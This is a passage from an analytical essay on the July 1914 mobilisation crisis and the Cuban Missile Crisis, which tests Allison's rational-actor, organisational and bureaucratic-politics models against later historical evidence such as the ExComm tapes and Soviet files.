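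### How mobilisation worked

In peacetime a continental army had only a fraction of its full strength. When a government ordered mobilisation, reservists travelled to their depots, collected uniforms and rifles and joined their regiments, which trains then carried to the frontier. Staff officers had worked out each train's route, speed and unloading point in advance. Germany moved about three million men in some 11,000 trains. An army could not easily change such a plan halfway, because a train on the wrong line held up those behind it and might separate troops from their guns and food.

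Germany could mobilise in about two weeks. Russia, with greater distances and fewer railways, needed around six weeks to assemble its full strength, although part of its army would be ready much earlier. The German war plan, which Alfred von Schlieffen had drawn up as chief of the general staff and his successor Helmuth von Moltke had revised, depended on this gap. Germany would send most of its army west, defeat France in about six weeks and then turn on Russia. If Russia started mobilising ten days before Germany, its full army would face a small German force for ten days before German reinforcements arrived from France.

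German planners chose to attack in the west first because they assumed that France would attack anyway if Germany fought Russia, to recover the territory it had lost in 1871 and to avoid facing a victorious Germany alone. French forces were also closer and more dangerous to German industry, while Moltke expected an offensive against Russia to be "an interminable affair". His uncle, who had held the same post until 1888, had planned a limited attack in the east and a defence in the west. Van Evera thinks his plan would have served Germany better in 1914.

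The German army's route west went through Belgium. Moltke had decided not to invade the Netherlands, so a large part of the army had to pass through a narrow stretch of country around the Belgian fortress of Liège, which controlled an important railway junction. German troops needed its bridges and tunnels intact, so they had to arrive before the Belgians could blow them up or fortify the ground between the forts. The plan therefore had special units of the standing army attack at once, without waiting for the reservists. This meant that Germany could not mobilise without attacking, whereas other countries could mobilise and then wait behind their borders.

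Bethmann, the German chancellor, understood that Germany would have to strike soon after Russia mobilised. He also knew that the army meant to cross Belgium, since Moltke drafted the demand for passage on 26 July and the Foreign Office sent it to Brussels in a sealed envelope three days later. But according to Van Evera, the general staff kept the planned attack on Liège secret from Bethmann and the navy minister, Admiral Tirpitz, and possibly even from the Kaiser. Bethmann therefore did not know how few hours would pass between the order to mobilise and the first act of war.

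### Russia's partial and general mobilisation

The Russian government met on 24 and 25 July, before the ultimatum expired. The foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, feared that Austria would take over Serbia and then Bulgaria, and that Germany would reach the Black Sea. He saw the Serbian and Bulgarian armies, which he put at half a million men, as a barrier to that advance. Russia had also given in to Austria and Germany over Bosnia five years earlier, and the most influential minister thought it important to show Germany that the concessions were over. The ministers decided to support Serbia even at the risk of war, and they began secret preparations so that Russia could mobilise faster later.

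Russia tried to keep its preparations secret. The orders began going out at four in the afternoon on 25 July, but the first reports reached Berlin early the next morning. By the afternoon of 27 July, German intelligence had concluded that Russia was preparing to mobilise. Trachtenberg argues that the attempt at secrecy shows the Russians knew how risky the measures were, since otherwise they could have taken them openly.

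Sazonov then tried a more limited measure. On 28 July Russia announced that it would mobilise against Austria alone, to back up its warnings to Vienna without directly threatening Germany. The generals explained only after the announcement that they had no plan for this. They said that improvising one would disrupt the railways so badly that Russia could not mobilise properly against Germany later. On 29 July Tsar Nicholas II approved a general mobilisation, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser, and ordered the partial one instead. Sazonov and the generals persuaded him to change his mind on the afternoon of 30 July, and the order for general mobilisation went out at six o'clock.

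Allison claimed that the tsar would have known he was choosing war if he had understood how his organisations would carry out the mobilisation order. He also claimed that the tsar could choose only between full mobilisation and none, because partial mobilisation "was not an organizational option".

The claim that partial mobilisation was not on the tsar's menu of options is half right. The tsar did order a partial mobilisation, and it was in force for about a day, but the army had no timetable for it. The reason is less clear. Russian officers expected Germany to join any war between Russia and Austria, so they thought a partial mobilisation would leave Russia exposed. Van Evera suspects that they therefore left it unplanned to keep civilians from choosing it, and then exaggerated its difficulties. If he is right, the tsar had no plan for partial mobilisation because his officers had made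 a strategic judgement for him, and the unthinking routine of Model II explains less than the bargaining of Model III.

The claim about the tsar's ignorance is weaker. Early on 29 July he telegraphed the Kaiser that he expected to be pushed into extreme measures that would lead to war. Germany had warned Russia on 26 and 29 July. Trachtenberg thinks it was common knowledge at the time that Germany needed to strike quickly, and he cites General Dobrorolsky, who ran the Russian army's mobilisation section and later wrote that the war was already decided on 24 July. Some evidence supports Allison. Sazonov told the German ambassador that the Russian army could stay under arms for weeks without crossing the border, and on 31 July the tsar promised the Kaiser that his troops would do nothing provocative while talks with Austria continued. They may have hoped that Germany would wait too. But the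 tsar had himself described the likely result of the order and hesitated over it for a day, and he seems to have concluded that delay was more dangerous.

Part of that danger was imaginary. Sazonov believed that Germany could quietly call up many of its reservists by personal notices and be well into mobilisation before anyone found out. He seems to have thought Russia could do much the same. The next morning the German ambassador astonished the Russian foreign ministry by arriving with one of the red posters that were calling up reservists all over St Petersburg.

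France did little to restrain Russia, its ally. President Raymond Poincaré feared losing the alliance, which would leave France alone against a stronger Germany. On 30 July the French government advised Russia to continue its military preparations but say it was slowing them. General Joseph Joffre, the French commander, told ministers that once Germany had begun calling up reservists, France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed doing the same.

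### Germany's ultimatums and the invasion of Belgium

Bethmann had thought the Russians were bluffing. On 29 July he learned of their partial mobilisation, and the same evening he heard from London that Britain would probably fight if France did. At three the next morning he told his ambassador in Vienna that Germany must refuse to let Austria drag it "wantonly and without regard to our advice" into a world war, and he pressed Austria to accept mediation. Later that day Moltke urged the Austrians to mobilise against Russia, arguing that every hour of delay made things worse. The conflicting messages led Berchtold to ask whether Moltke or Bethmann was in charge in Berlin.

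Reliable news of the Russian general mobilisation reached Berlin shortly before noon on 31 July. Within about an hour Germany ordered its own preliminary measures. It then gave Russia twelve hours to stop all military preparations and France eighteen hours to promise neutrality. Russia did not comply, and on 1 August Germany declared war on it and ordered general mobilisation. France had ordered its own mobilisation that afternoon.

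Just after signing the mobilisation order, the Kaiser received a telegram from his ambassador in London. The ambassador thought the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, was offering to keep France neutral if Germany did not attack it. The Kaiser was delighted and told Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke said this was impossible because the deployment of millions "cannot be improvised", and that the Kaiser would get a disorganised mob with no supplies. The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle would have given him a different answer. He ordered the troops about to enter Luxembourg to halt, though a few had already crossed the border. Around eleven that night, a telegram from King George V made clear there had been a misunderstanding, and the Kaiser told Moltke to do as he liked.

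General Hermann von Staab, a former head of the army's railway section, took Moltke's answer as an insult to the section. In the 1920s he published a book with maps and charts to show that the railways could have moved four of the seven western armies to the east by 15 August, leaving three to hold off France. Staab had a reputation to defend, and his plan was worked out only on paper. But Van Evera reports that many others also think German soldiers exaggerated the difficulty of moving armies east, and the general staff had kept an eastern plan up to date until 1913.

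Even if Staab was right that Germany could have sent its army east, doing so could not have kept the peace. Germany was declaring war on Russia that evening, and Grey had not offered to keep France out. An eastern deployment might have spared Belgium and delayed Britain's entry. The famous exchange is therefore good evidence that the plan affected where the war spread, but not that it caused the war.

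On 2 August Germany demanded free passage through Belgium and gave the Belgians twelve hours to reply. They refused. Germany declared war on France on 3 August and invaded Belgium the next day. Several British cabinet ministers had been ready to resign rather than fight for France, but the attack on a neutral country that Britain had promised to protect persuaded most of them to support war. Britain was at war by midnight on 4 August. Liège held out longer than the Germans had hoped, but they took it in time for the advance into France.

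### War by timetable and the cult of the offensive

The historian A. J. P. Taylor called the result a "war by timetable". In his account, governments mobilised to frighten one another, as they had before, and then found that the railway plans did not allow them to stop. Tuchman wrote in *The Guns of August* that the heads of state tried to back away but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". Trachtenberg remarks that such accounts have always been attractive because they absolve the political leaders of every country. Krasner makes a similar complaint about Vietnam.

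Van Evera traced the armies' hurried plans to a mistaken belief that attackers had the advantage. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence much stronger, as recent wars in South Africa and Manchuria had shown, but European armies drew the opposite conclusion. Ferdinand Foch, a leading French military thinker, even tried to prove that better guns favoured the attack. Suppose 2,000 men attack 1,000, and each man fires once a minute. The attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. With guns that fire ten times a minute, their lead grows to 10,000. Foch considered only this difference and overlooked the ratio, which stays at two to one. He also ignored the protection that trenches gave defenders while attackers advanced in the open.

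If attacking is easy, a small lead in numbers or time can decide a war. A state then has reason to mobilise before its rival, to hide its preparations, and to fight now if its rival will be stronger in three years. Allies also matter more, because the defeat of one exposes the others. Generals and ministers talked this way in 1914. A Russian general warned of losing the war "before we had time to unsheath our sword". In the mobilisation game, a belief that attacking is easy increases the first-mover advantage, even if the belief is false.

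Van Evera estimated that a country could gain at most roughly two to four days by going first, because governments detected most of their rivals' secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response within a day or two. Leaders thought that such a gap mattered. But Germany and Russia also gave open warnings at several points, and the Prussian war minister, General Falkenhayn, said Germany could acceptably mobilise two or three days after Russia, since it would still finish mobilising first, though at other moments he favoured moving quickly. Van Evera concludes only that the desire to go first contributed to the war "in some modest measure".

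He argues more broadly that statesmen would have felt much less pressure throughout if they had known the real strength of the defence. His argument also explains why Grey found it so hard to restrain Russia. All the Russian plans were for attack, so Grey could not ask Russia to limit itself to defensive preparations. He could only ask it to stay unprepared, which he thought unreasonable.

The political scientist Jack Snyder, writing at the same time, put more weight on the interests of the general staffs. An attacking army can choose the time and place and carry out what it has rehearsed, while a defending army has to react to its enemy's plan. Officers therefore had reasons to prefer attacking, and those reasons had little to do with battlefield evidence.

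Scott Sagan, another political scientist, objected in 1986 that the offensive plans were less foolish than this suggests, because each power had an ally to rescue. If the French had stayed behind their forts, Germany could have sent more troops against Russia, and if Russia had not attacked, France would have faced almost the whole German army. Germany could not protect Austria just by guarding its own border. On this argument, the powers would still have wanted to attack even if they had understood how much trenches and machine guns helped defenders, so long as they kept the same alliances. Sagan's point holds for Russia at least, since its army invaded East Prussia in August before it was ready because its commanders had promised France an early attack.

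There is also evidence that senior leaders did not share the cult's confidence. Trachtenberg draws on the German historian Stig Förster, who found that Moltke had predicted in 1905 that a war with France alone would be long and exhausting even for the victor. Studies inside the general staff cast doubt on whether Germany could surround and destroy the French army at all. Moltke still wanted war soon because he thought Germany's chances would only get worse, which a belief in easy victory cannot explain. He might have held this view because he believed Russia would one day be able to overrun Germany.

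### The dispute over German responsibility

In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany went to war deliberately. In his account, its leaders decided on war in principle at a meeting in December 1912, used the murder at Sarajevo as their opportunity, and spent July arranging for Russia to look like the aggressor. For decades many historians accepted his main conclusion.

Trachtenberg checked Fischer's footnotes and found several that do not support the text. To show that Russia's general mobilisation need not have led to war, Fischer quoted Bethmann as saying on 30 July that Russia did not want war and that Austria had forced it to mobilise. But Bethmann was summarising Sazonov's defence of the partial mobilisation, and could not have meant the general one because Berlin had not yet heard of it. Nearly all historians have dropped the claim about 1912, and Fischer later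 denied having made it.

A more moderate version of the case survives these corrections. Gottfried von Jagow, head of the German Foreign Office, wrote on 18 July that he did not want a preventive war, meaning one fought now for fear of a worse one later, but that Germany "ought not to shirk it" if the conflict arose. Bethmann admitted during the war that it had been preventive "in a certain sense". Keir Lieber, a political scientist, argued in 2007 that German leaders had expected a long and terrible war and accepted it anyway. He concluded that neither the cult of the offensive nor a loss of control explains their actions.

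Trachtenberg replies that French and Russian leaders thought in similar ways. On 30 July a senior French general wrote that there would never be a better strategic occasion, and on 6 August Poincaré feared that Germany might accept an American offer of mediation. Two critics in the same forum reject the comparison. Stephen Schuker says that the people who thought this way in France and Russia were mostly soldiers, who had little power there. Dale Copeland says that the French and Russians preferred peace and prepared to fight only because they thought war was days away. Germany, he says, preferred a continental war even to a successful local one against Serbia.

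Much therefore depends on how German leaders ranked the possible outcomes. In a 1990 article on each government's preferences and constraints, Jack Levy ranked Germany's preferences as a local war, then a continental war, then a negotiated peace, and last a world war involving Britain. Van Evera's ranking is similar. A government with those preferences has good reason to press on while it expects Britain to stay out, and to look for a way back once it no longer does. That fits Bethmann's change of course on the night of 29 July. But news of Russia's partial mobilisation had arrived only hours before the British warning, and Trachtenberg thinks Bethmann was responding to the Russian news. The timing alone cannot settle which explanation is right. Either way, the telegram to Vienna is hard to reconcile with Copeland's view that Germany most wanted a continental war.

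Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) takes a position between the railway thesis and Fischer's. Clark treats the war as the work of leaders in several capitals who made real choices but did not foresee their combined result. He gives more weight than Fischer to Serbian ambitions and to the Russian preparations of 24 and 25 July, which he thinks greatly increased the likelihood of a general war. His account is the closest to the idea of locally rational decisions. Trachtenberg admires the book but finds it strange that Clark ignores Bethmann's telegram. He also disputes Clark's claim that Sazonov never accepted any Austrian right to punish Serbia, since on 27 July Sazonov spoke of giving Serbia a "deserved lesson" while sparing its sovereignty.

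### Which decisions the plans constrained

Germany promised Austria its support, Austria wrote an ultimatum that Serbia would reject and then declared war, and Russia began secret preparations on 25 July. Railway plans forced none of these decisions, although Russia's slow mobilisation made an early start attractive. Ministers had days or weeks to think, and each of them accepted some risk of a European war. The National Interest's *The Great War* attributes the war to cumulative bad judgments, including Germany's support for the ultimatum. That decision can be called locally rational only if one accepts the German leaders' fear of a stronger Russia by 1917, which Schuker thinks had little basis.

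The plans mattered much more from 29 July. They made a partial mobilisation unattractive to Russia and gave Germany a strong reason to act within days of a general Russian mobilisation. They also turned a war over Serbia into an attack on France and Belgium, which brought Britain in. Trachtenberg largely accepts that Russia's general mobilisation cut short a negotiation that might have succeeded. Grey had told Germany that he could obtain satisfaction for Austria, and on 31 July he was ready to stand aside if France and Russia refused a reasonable German proposal. But the military measures had made the governments take negotiation seriously in the first place. Until the last days, hardly anyone had worked out terms that would punish Serbia but leave it independent.

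Earlier Balkan crises offer a rough test of whether another crisis would have ended as July 1914 did. They had passed without a general war, as the moderator of a panel of historians observes in Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014). In November 1912 the Russian war minister pressed for military measures against Austria, but the prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, had them stopped because he thought they might well lead to war. Armies already depended on railways and reservists, so this dependence did not make war inevitable, and one minister's restraint seems to have made some difference. But most of the cabinet had sided against Kokovtsov, and the tsar dismissed him early in 1914. The Russian army had also learned that it had missed a secret Austrian mobilisation in 1912, which made it less willing to wait the next time.

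Earlier choices had limited the options available in late July. German officers had stopped updating the eastern plan and added the surprise attack on Liège, and Russian officers had prepared no plan for mobilising against Austria alone. Sazonov learned that no such plan existed only after he had announced the partial mobilisation to the rest of Europe.

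## The Cuban Missile Crisis: how the United States came to choose a blockade

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed western Cuba. The next afternoon analysts found Soviet medium-range ballistic missiles in the pictures. On 16 October President John F. Kennedy called together a group of advisers, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExComm), and they argued in secret for most of a week. On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade on weapons bound for Cuba, which he called a quarantine to avoid legal difficulties, and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. The crisis ended on 28 October, when Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. During the crisis Kennedy told his brother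 that the risk of nuclear war was between one in three and one in two. Allison (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, thinks nothing historians have found since makes the danger look smaller.

In his 1968 paper, Allison explained the choice of a blockade three times, once with each model. He relied heavily on memoirs by Kennedy's aides, journalists' books and congressional hearings. Historians now also have Kennedy's recordings of the ExComm meetings, internal CIA papers and Soviet documents, and these sources contradict the paper in several places.

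### Model I: six options

In the Model I account, ExComm considered six kinds of response. One was to do nothing. Americans had long lived within range of Soviet missiles, and the United States had bases near Soviet borders, so the larger danger might be an American overreaction.

Diplomacy was another option, but the Soviet Union could veto any action by the United Nations, and a Soviet diplomat was chairing the Security Council that month. Missile crews would finish preparing the missiles while the diplomats talked. At a summit, the Soviets would demand concessions, especially on the Jupiters, American nuclear missiles in Turkey and Italy. A secret offer to Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, seemed pointless because Soviet troops controlled the missiles.

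An invasion would remove Castro as well as the missiles. But American soldiers would have to fight Soviet troops, whose number Washington estimated at 20,000, and Moscow might respond by moving against West Berlin. An air strike would be quicker, but it would kill Russians and might miss some of the missiles. Several advisers also disliked the idea of a surprise attack by a great power on a small island, which they called a "Pearl Harbor in reverse".

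A blockade had serious faults too. It did nothing directly about the missiles already in Cuba, and if a Soviet captain refused to stop, the United States would have to fire first. But it showed determination without killing anyone at the outset, and it left Khrushchev to decide whether to risk a clash in the Caribbean, where the American navy was far stronger. Kennedy could also keep an air strike or an invasion in reserve.

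This is a good explanation if one accepts that the missiles had to be removed. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, at first did not. He told ExComm that "a missile is a missile", and that it made no great difference whether you were killed by one from Cuba or one from the Soviet Union. Kennedy, however, had publicly warned on 4 and 13 September that he would not tolerate offensive missiles in Cuba. A rational leader has reason to keep such a commitment, since rivals may otherwise ignore the next one. But Kennedy had made it largely to answer Republican critics before the November congressional elections, while his officials were denying that any such missiles were there. Model I assumes the goal of removing the missiles, and a good part of that goal came from domestic politics.

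### Model II: how Washington found the missiles

Kennedy later said that he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had had less time to think, so it matters when the United States discovered the missiles. Allison attributed the timing to the routines of the intelligence agencies.

Information about Cuba came from shipping reports, refugees, agents and U-2 photographs. The refugees were the least reliable. In 1959, before the Soviet Union had sent Cuba any weapons, the CIA already had a five-inch-thick file of reports about missiles there. Shipping analysts noticed in September 1962 that two Soviet lumber ships with large hatches were riding high in the water, and worked out that they must be carrying bulky cargo. But the analysts knew the Soviet Union was short of ships, so its use of lumber ships did not seem odd.

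On 12 September a CIA agent saw the back of a strategic missile on a Cuban road. Agents' reports typically took nine to twelve days to reach Washington, because they passed through several hands and speeding them up would have endangered people. This one arrived on 21 September, two days after the heads of the intelligence agencies had approved an estimate that Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba would be "incompatible with Soviet policy".

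Allison called that judgment reasonable on the information available. Lehman (1962), in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, an internal review written weeks after the discovery, partly agrees. The Soviet Union had never before placed such missiles outside its own territory, and no eyewitness report of the missiles in Cuba had reached Washington by 19 September. But Lehman thought the estimate gave too little weight to the speed of the build-up and to the likelihood that Soviet crews were running the new installations. Soviet crews had also taken Indonesian submarines on war patrols only weeks earlier, which showed that Moscow would accept more risk than before. This evidence could have made the estimate more cautious. Lehman also found no sign that anyone had cited the estimate as a reason to stop flying over Cuba.

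The gap in the photographs did more harm. No U-2 photographed the western end of Cuba between 5 September and 14 October. In Allison's account, an interagency committee moved the flights away from that area after China shot down a Taiwanese-flown U-2 on 9 September. Soviet crews were completing anti-aircraft missile sites there, and intelligence officers feared that losing another U-2 would cause an outcry and force them to stop using the plane altogether.

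Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, attributes the decision to more senior officials. On 10 September McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, gave the committee's chairman half an hour to answer three questions, one of which was whether anyone planning the flights might want to provoke an incident. That afternoon Bundy withdrew approval for the one remaining September flight. A few hours later, in Bundy's office, Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, replaced it with four cautious flights, and the CIA's acting director gave in. Two of the flights stayed over international waters and two briefly crossed small parts of central and eastern Cuba.

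Rusk feared that losing a plane would upset negotiations over Berlin and turn opinion abroad against the United States. He and Bundy also remembered the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba that the CIA had organised in April 1961, and suspected that some officials wanted an excuse for another. They had reason to suspect this, because in August 1962 the CIA's director, John McCone, had suggested faking a provocation at Guantánamo, the American naval base in Cuba, to justify overthrowing Castro.

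Apparently nobody put the restriction into a written order. Lehman found no record of a decision to keep the U-2s away from anti-aircraft missiles, but he found that planners had to promise this before anyone would approve their routes. Officials wrote memos that day about Bundy's questions and the Cuban flights, but the CIA released several key papers on the affair only in the early 2000s, so Allison could hardly have known of them in 1968. The CIA also routinely cancelled any flight if forecasters expected more than 25 per cent cloud. In the hurricane season, this made the restriction worse by stretching the four flights out until 7 October. The first missile equipment had probably reached its sites around 17 September, so normal flights might have found it up to four weeks earlier.

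Allison singled out the ten days between 4 October, when the committee agreed that a plane should photograph western Cuba, and the flight on 14 October. The State Department wanted a less risky method, such as a drone, while the CIA and the Air Force argued over which of them should fly. He thought such a dispute was nearly inevitable when a job fell between two organisations.

Holland accounts for the ten days differently. About half went to a study of alternatives that the State Department had requested. On 9 October Kennedy approved a single quick pass, after an expert had put the odds of losing the plane at one in six. The remaining days went to bad weather and to training an Air Force pilot on the CIA's more powerful U-2. Air Force Magazine (2005) adds that Kennedy wanted to avoid another scandal over a downed CIA plane, like the one in 1960, when Soviet forces shot down Gary Powers.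 The CIA and the Air Force may well have quarrelled, but using an Air Force pilot also suited Kennedy.

Allison also credited a Colonel Wright with noticing that the anti-aircraft sites near the town of San Cristóbal formed the same pattern as those protecting strategic missiles in the Soviet Union. According to Holland, CIA officers had already used an agent's report to mark out a suspicious area there. They asked Wright, who worked for the Pentagon's intelligence agency, to request the flight because they feared the White House would distrust a request from the CIA.

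Some scholars doubt that the delay made any difference. Raymond Garthoff, a leading historian of the crisis, argued that finding the missiles a week or two earlier would not have changed Kennedy's situation. Holland replies that if the Americans had found them a week or so later, analysts would have judged some of the missiles ready to fire, and ExComm would have had to deliberate under that threat.

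### The Air Force's plan

Most of ExComm, including the president, at first favoured a "surgical" air strike that would hit only the missiles. Allison shows that the Air Force, which already had plans for attacking Cuba, instead designed a strike to guarantee success. Its planners added airports, storage depots and, for the Navy's sake, the guns facing Guantánamo to the targets, which brought the plan to as many as 500 sorties (individual flights by attacking aircraft). Members of ExComm who had imagined a small operation were bewildered, and the plan helped to turn advisers towards the blockade.

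On Sunday 21 October Kennedy asked once more whether a small strike would work. General Walter Sweeney, the head of Tactical Air Command, said he could guarantee no more than 90 per cent effectiveness. Allison thought the answer was wrong. The Air Force had classed the missiles as "mobile", and its estimators had therefore rejected a limited strike without studying it in detail. Civilian experts looked into it the following week, learned that moving a missile and setting it up again took six days, and concluded that a small strike could succeed. It then went back on the list of options.

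Even so, a 90 per cent chance of destroying each nuclear missile would probably leave some intact. If there were 20 missiles and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of surviving, two would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 20 would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Allison gives no figure for the civilians' more hopeful estimate, so it is hard to say whether it would have reassured Kennedy. A small strike would also still have killed Russians without warning. There is therefore better evidence that the Air Force's routines shaped the strike option than that a mistaken estimate decided the outcome.

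### Model III: bargaining in ExComm

In Allison's account, the blockade won because the advisers President Kennedy trusted most supported it. By Wednesday evening, McNamara had joined with Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, and Theodore Sorensen, his speechwriter. The supporters of an air strike included McCone, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, and Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State. The president tentatively chose the blockade on Thursday. When supporters of an air strike reopened the argument on Friday, Robert Kennedy told them flatly that the president could not possibly order one. A formal meeting on Saturday approved the blockade.

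The recordings changed this picture. The historian Sheldon Stern, who worked at the Kennedy Library, was the first person from outside ExComm to hear them. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, he discusses Robert Kennedy's remark on the first day that bombing the missile sites and airports would "kill an awful lot of people". Arthur Schlesinger quoted it in a 1978 biography as proof that Robert Kennedy had been a dove from the start. On the tape, Robert Kennedy was arguing that bombing was too weak a response and that the United States should invade. His memoir of the crisis, *Thirteen Days*, leaves this out. In another History News Network article, Stern says that Robert Kennedy supported the blockade only briefly and reluctantly.

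| | Position in Allison's 1968 paper | What Stern reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Robert Kennedy** | Opposed an air strike from the outset, on moral grounds | Pressed for an invasion and later revived the idea of bombing |
| **McNamara** | Would have accepted the missiles, then led the case for a blockade | Also called for a full invasion, and opposed trading missiles |
| **Rusk** | Leaned towards an air strike, then presented the case for a blockade | Alone in openly challenging Robert Kennedy's hawkish proposals |
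| **Joint Chiefs** | Wanted to attack and be rid of Castro | Never accepted the blockade |

The recordings are noisy, and transcripts of them can mislead. As Holland reports in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, According to Harvard*, the 1997 edition by Ernest May and Philip Zelikow (later Allison's co-author) quotes the president as saying "signs of life to begin this air strike". But Stern heard him say, "We had decided Saturday night to begin this air strike on Tuesday." May and Zelikow later published much better transcripts.

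An official's post only sometimes predicted what he would argue. As their posts would suggest, the Joint Chiefs wanted to use force and Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, proposed a negotiated settlement. But McNamara, who ran the Defense Department, disagreed with the Chiefs, who belonged to it, about whether the missiles mattered. Bernstein pointed out that Robert Kennedy's job as attorney general did not explain his hawkish views, and suggested that an adviser's personality and general experience often matter more than his post. A defender of Allison could reply that Robert Kennedy also oversaw Operation Mongoose, the secret American campaign to subvert Castro's government. That role may well have influenced him. But if analysts can choose, after the event, whichever of an adviser's posts fits his opinion, they can't use posts to predict opinions.

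### The trade over missiles in Turkey

On 26 October Khrushchev offered to withdraw his missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he demanded that it also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. According to Stern's History News Network article, nearly all of President Kennedy's advisers urged him to refuse the trade, but he overruled them and accepted it in secret. Holland says the administration hid the bargain so well that it remained an unconfirmed rumour for nearly three decades. For years the accepted story was that the Americans, at Robert Kennedy's suggestion, had cleverly answered Khrushchev's first letter and ignored the second.

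According to Allison's 1968 paper, Kennedy rejected this exchange when Stevenson suggested it on 20 October, on the grounds that a concession in the middle of a crisis could destroy the Western alliance. Stern found that Kennedy had raised the idea himself earlier that week. Allison also repeats the claim that Kennedy had already ordered the Jupiters out of Turkey. If he had, their continued presence would have been a good example of organisations disregarding their leader. Stern says that Kennedy had discussed removing them but never gave the order. Kennedy had decided to go ahead with activating them, and the Americans were due to hand one site over to Turkish control that month.

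### The Navy's blockade line and the McNamara–Anderson quarrel

Two of Allison's best-known stories concern the Navy, and both are disputed. According to published accounts, Kennedy ordered the Navy on 23 October to move the blockade line closer to Cuba, to give Khrushchev more time to decide, and the Navy obeyed under protest. Allison suspected that the Navy never moved the line. Early on 26 October, a destroyer's boarding party searched the *Marcula*, a Lebanese freighter chartered by the Soviet Union, 180 miles north-east of Nassau. The Navy had been trailing the freighter since about half past ten the night before. Allison calculated from the times and distances that the destroyer must have been waiting on the original line, 500 miles from Cuba's eastern tip.

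He also worked out that at least one Soviet tanker had crossed the line before the first officially reported contact with a Soviet ship. He thought the Navy's resistance had probably forced Kennedy to let it through, though he admitted that this was partly speculation. This is thin evidence that the Navy disobeyed Kennedy. One destroyer's position does not show what its orders were, and Kennedy may have let the tanker pass to give Khrushchev time. The Americans let the tanker *Bucharest* pass on 25 October, hailing it but not boarding it.

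The other story is about McNamara's visit to the Navy's command centre on 24 October. He asked Admiral George Anderson, the chief of naval operations, who would make the first interception and whether there were Russian speakers on board. Anderson reportedly waved the manual of Navy regulations at him and shouted, "It's all in there." He then told McNamara to go back to his office and let the Navy run the blockade. Allison took the dialogue from a 1966 book by the journalist Elie Abel. Even if the dialogue is accurate, it shows two men arguing over who was in charge and gives little evidence of what the ships did.

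### Khrushchev's decision to deploy

Khrushchev wanted to protect Castro and to reduce the large American lead in nuclear missiles, according to *Nuclear Folly*, The American Scholar's review of a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy. The fear of an invasion had some basis. Holland thinks Operation Mongoose played a significant part in causing the crisis, although Castro was wrong to expect an American attack. Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, agrees with Stern that the Kennedy administration bore "a substantial share of the responsibility" for the crisis.

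Radchenko and Zubok (2023), in *Blundering on the brink*, used newly released Soviet files to show how poorly Khrushchev had planned the operation. Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, who commanded the Soviet missile forces but knew little about missiles, visited Cuba disguised as an agricultural expert. He reported that the island's palm trees would hide the weapons. In July General Igor Statsenko flew over the proposed sites and saw that they would not, because the trees stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered only a sixteenth of the ground. He and his fellow officers told their superiors, but the warning apparently never reached Khrushchev. Radchenko and Zubok call the deployment a gamble that depended on "improbably good luck". The Wilson Center, which has published many of the files, finds evidence of Soviet ineptness throughout them.

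These records show the risk of inferring motives from details, as Model I analysts often do. Someone who saw missiles standing in the open might conclude that Moscow wanted the Americans to find them, when Khrushchev had relied on bad advice that trees would hide them. In September, McCone similarly inferred that the Soviets were installing anti-aircraft missiles to stop U-2s from seeing something worse. Offensive missiles were on their way, but Holland notes that Soviet planners meant the anti-aircraft missiles only to protect the offensive missiles from air attack.

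The warning about the trees apparently never reached Khrushchev, so it does not count against the local rationality of his decision. Kennedy's public warnings are stronger evidence against it. They came months after Khrushchev had decided, too late to deter him. But he heard the warning of 4 September before the first missiles reached Cuba, and he let the ships continue.

### Which model fits which part

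Model II best explains the air-strike plan and the failure to hide the missiles. In both cases leaders relied on what an organisation told them it could do, and the organisation had not examined the question properly. The model explains the American discovery less well, although this was one of Allison's main examples. The slow reports from agents and the cloud rule were real routines, but Bundy and Rusk caused most of the gap by restricting the flights for political reasons.

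That makes September a better case for Model III than the ExComm debates. Officials who were worried about Berlin, the elections, the Bay of Pigs and the future of the U-2 settled on a compromise that left western Cuba unwatched for over a month, even though none of them wanted to miss a missile base. In October the advisers argued just as hard, but the president could end the argument. On 27 October he overruled almost all of them. If bargaining among officials had settled the matter, the United States would have refused the trade.

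The choice of the blockade and the settlement therefore fit Model I reasonably well if we treat Kennedy, rather than the nation, as the actor. His aims included avoiding a nuclear war, keeping his September promise and not looking weak before an election. Khrushchev likewise seems to have decided largely by himself to send the missiles. Both men had less control over how pilots, submarine crews and missile batteries carried out their orders than over the decisions themselves.

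## The Cuban Missile Crisis: acts that neither leader ordered

On 24 October the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, went to DEFCON 2, the last alert level before general war. By 26 October the Soviet troops in Cuba thought an invasion was imminent. In those days people on both sides did several dangerous things that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had ordered. Such acts risk inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows through acts that the leaders did not order or did not expect to escalate it.

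Glaeser (2025), in *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, argues that calling such events accidents hides how predictable they are. Soldiers in barracks follow regulations and answer to a distant chain of command, but in the field they act on what they can see, on fear and on the judgement of whoever is nearest. Yet each leader assumed that he controlled his own forces and that his opponent had ordered everything the other side did.

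### A missile test and two false alarms

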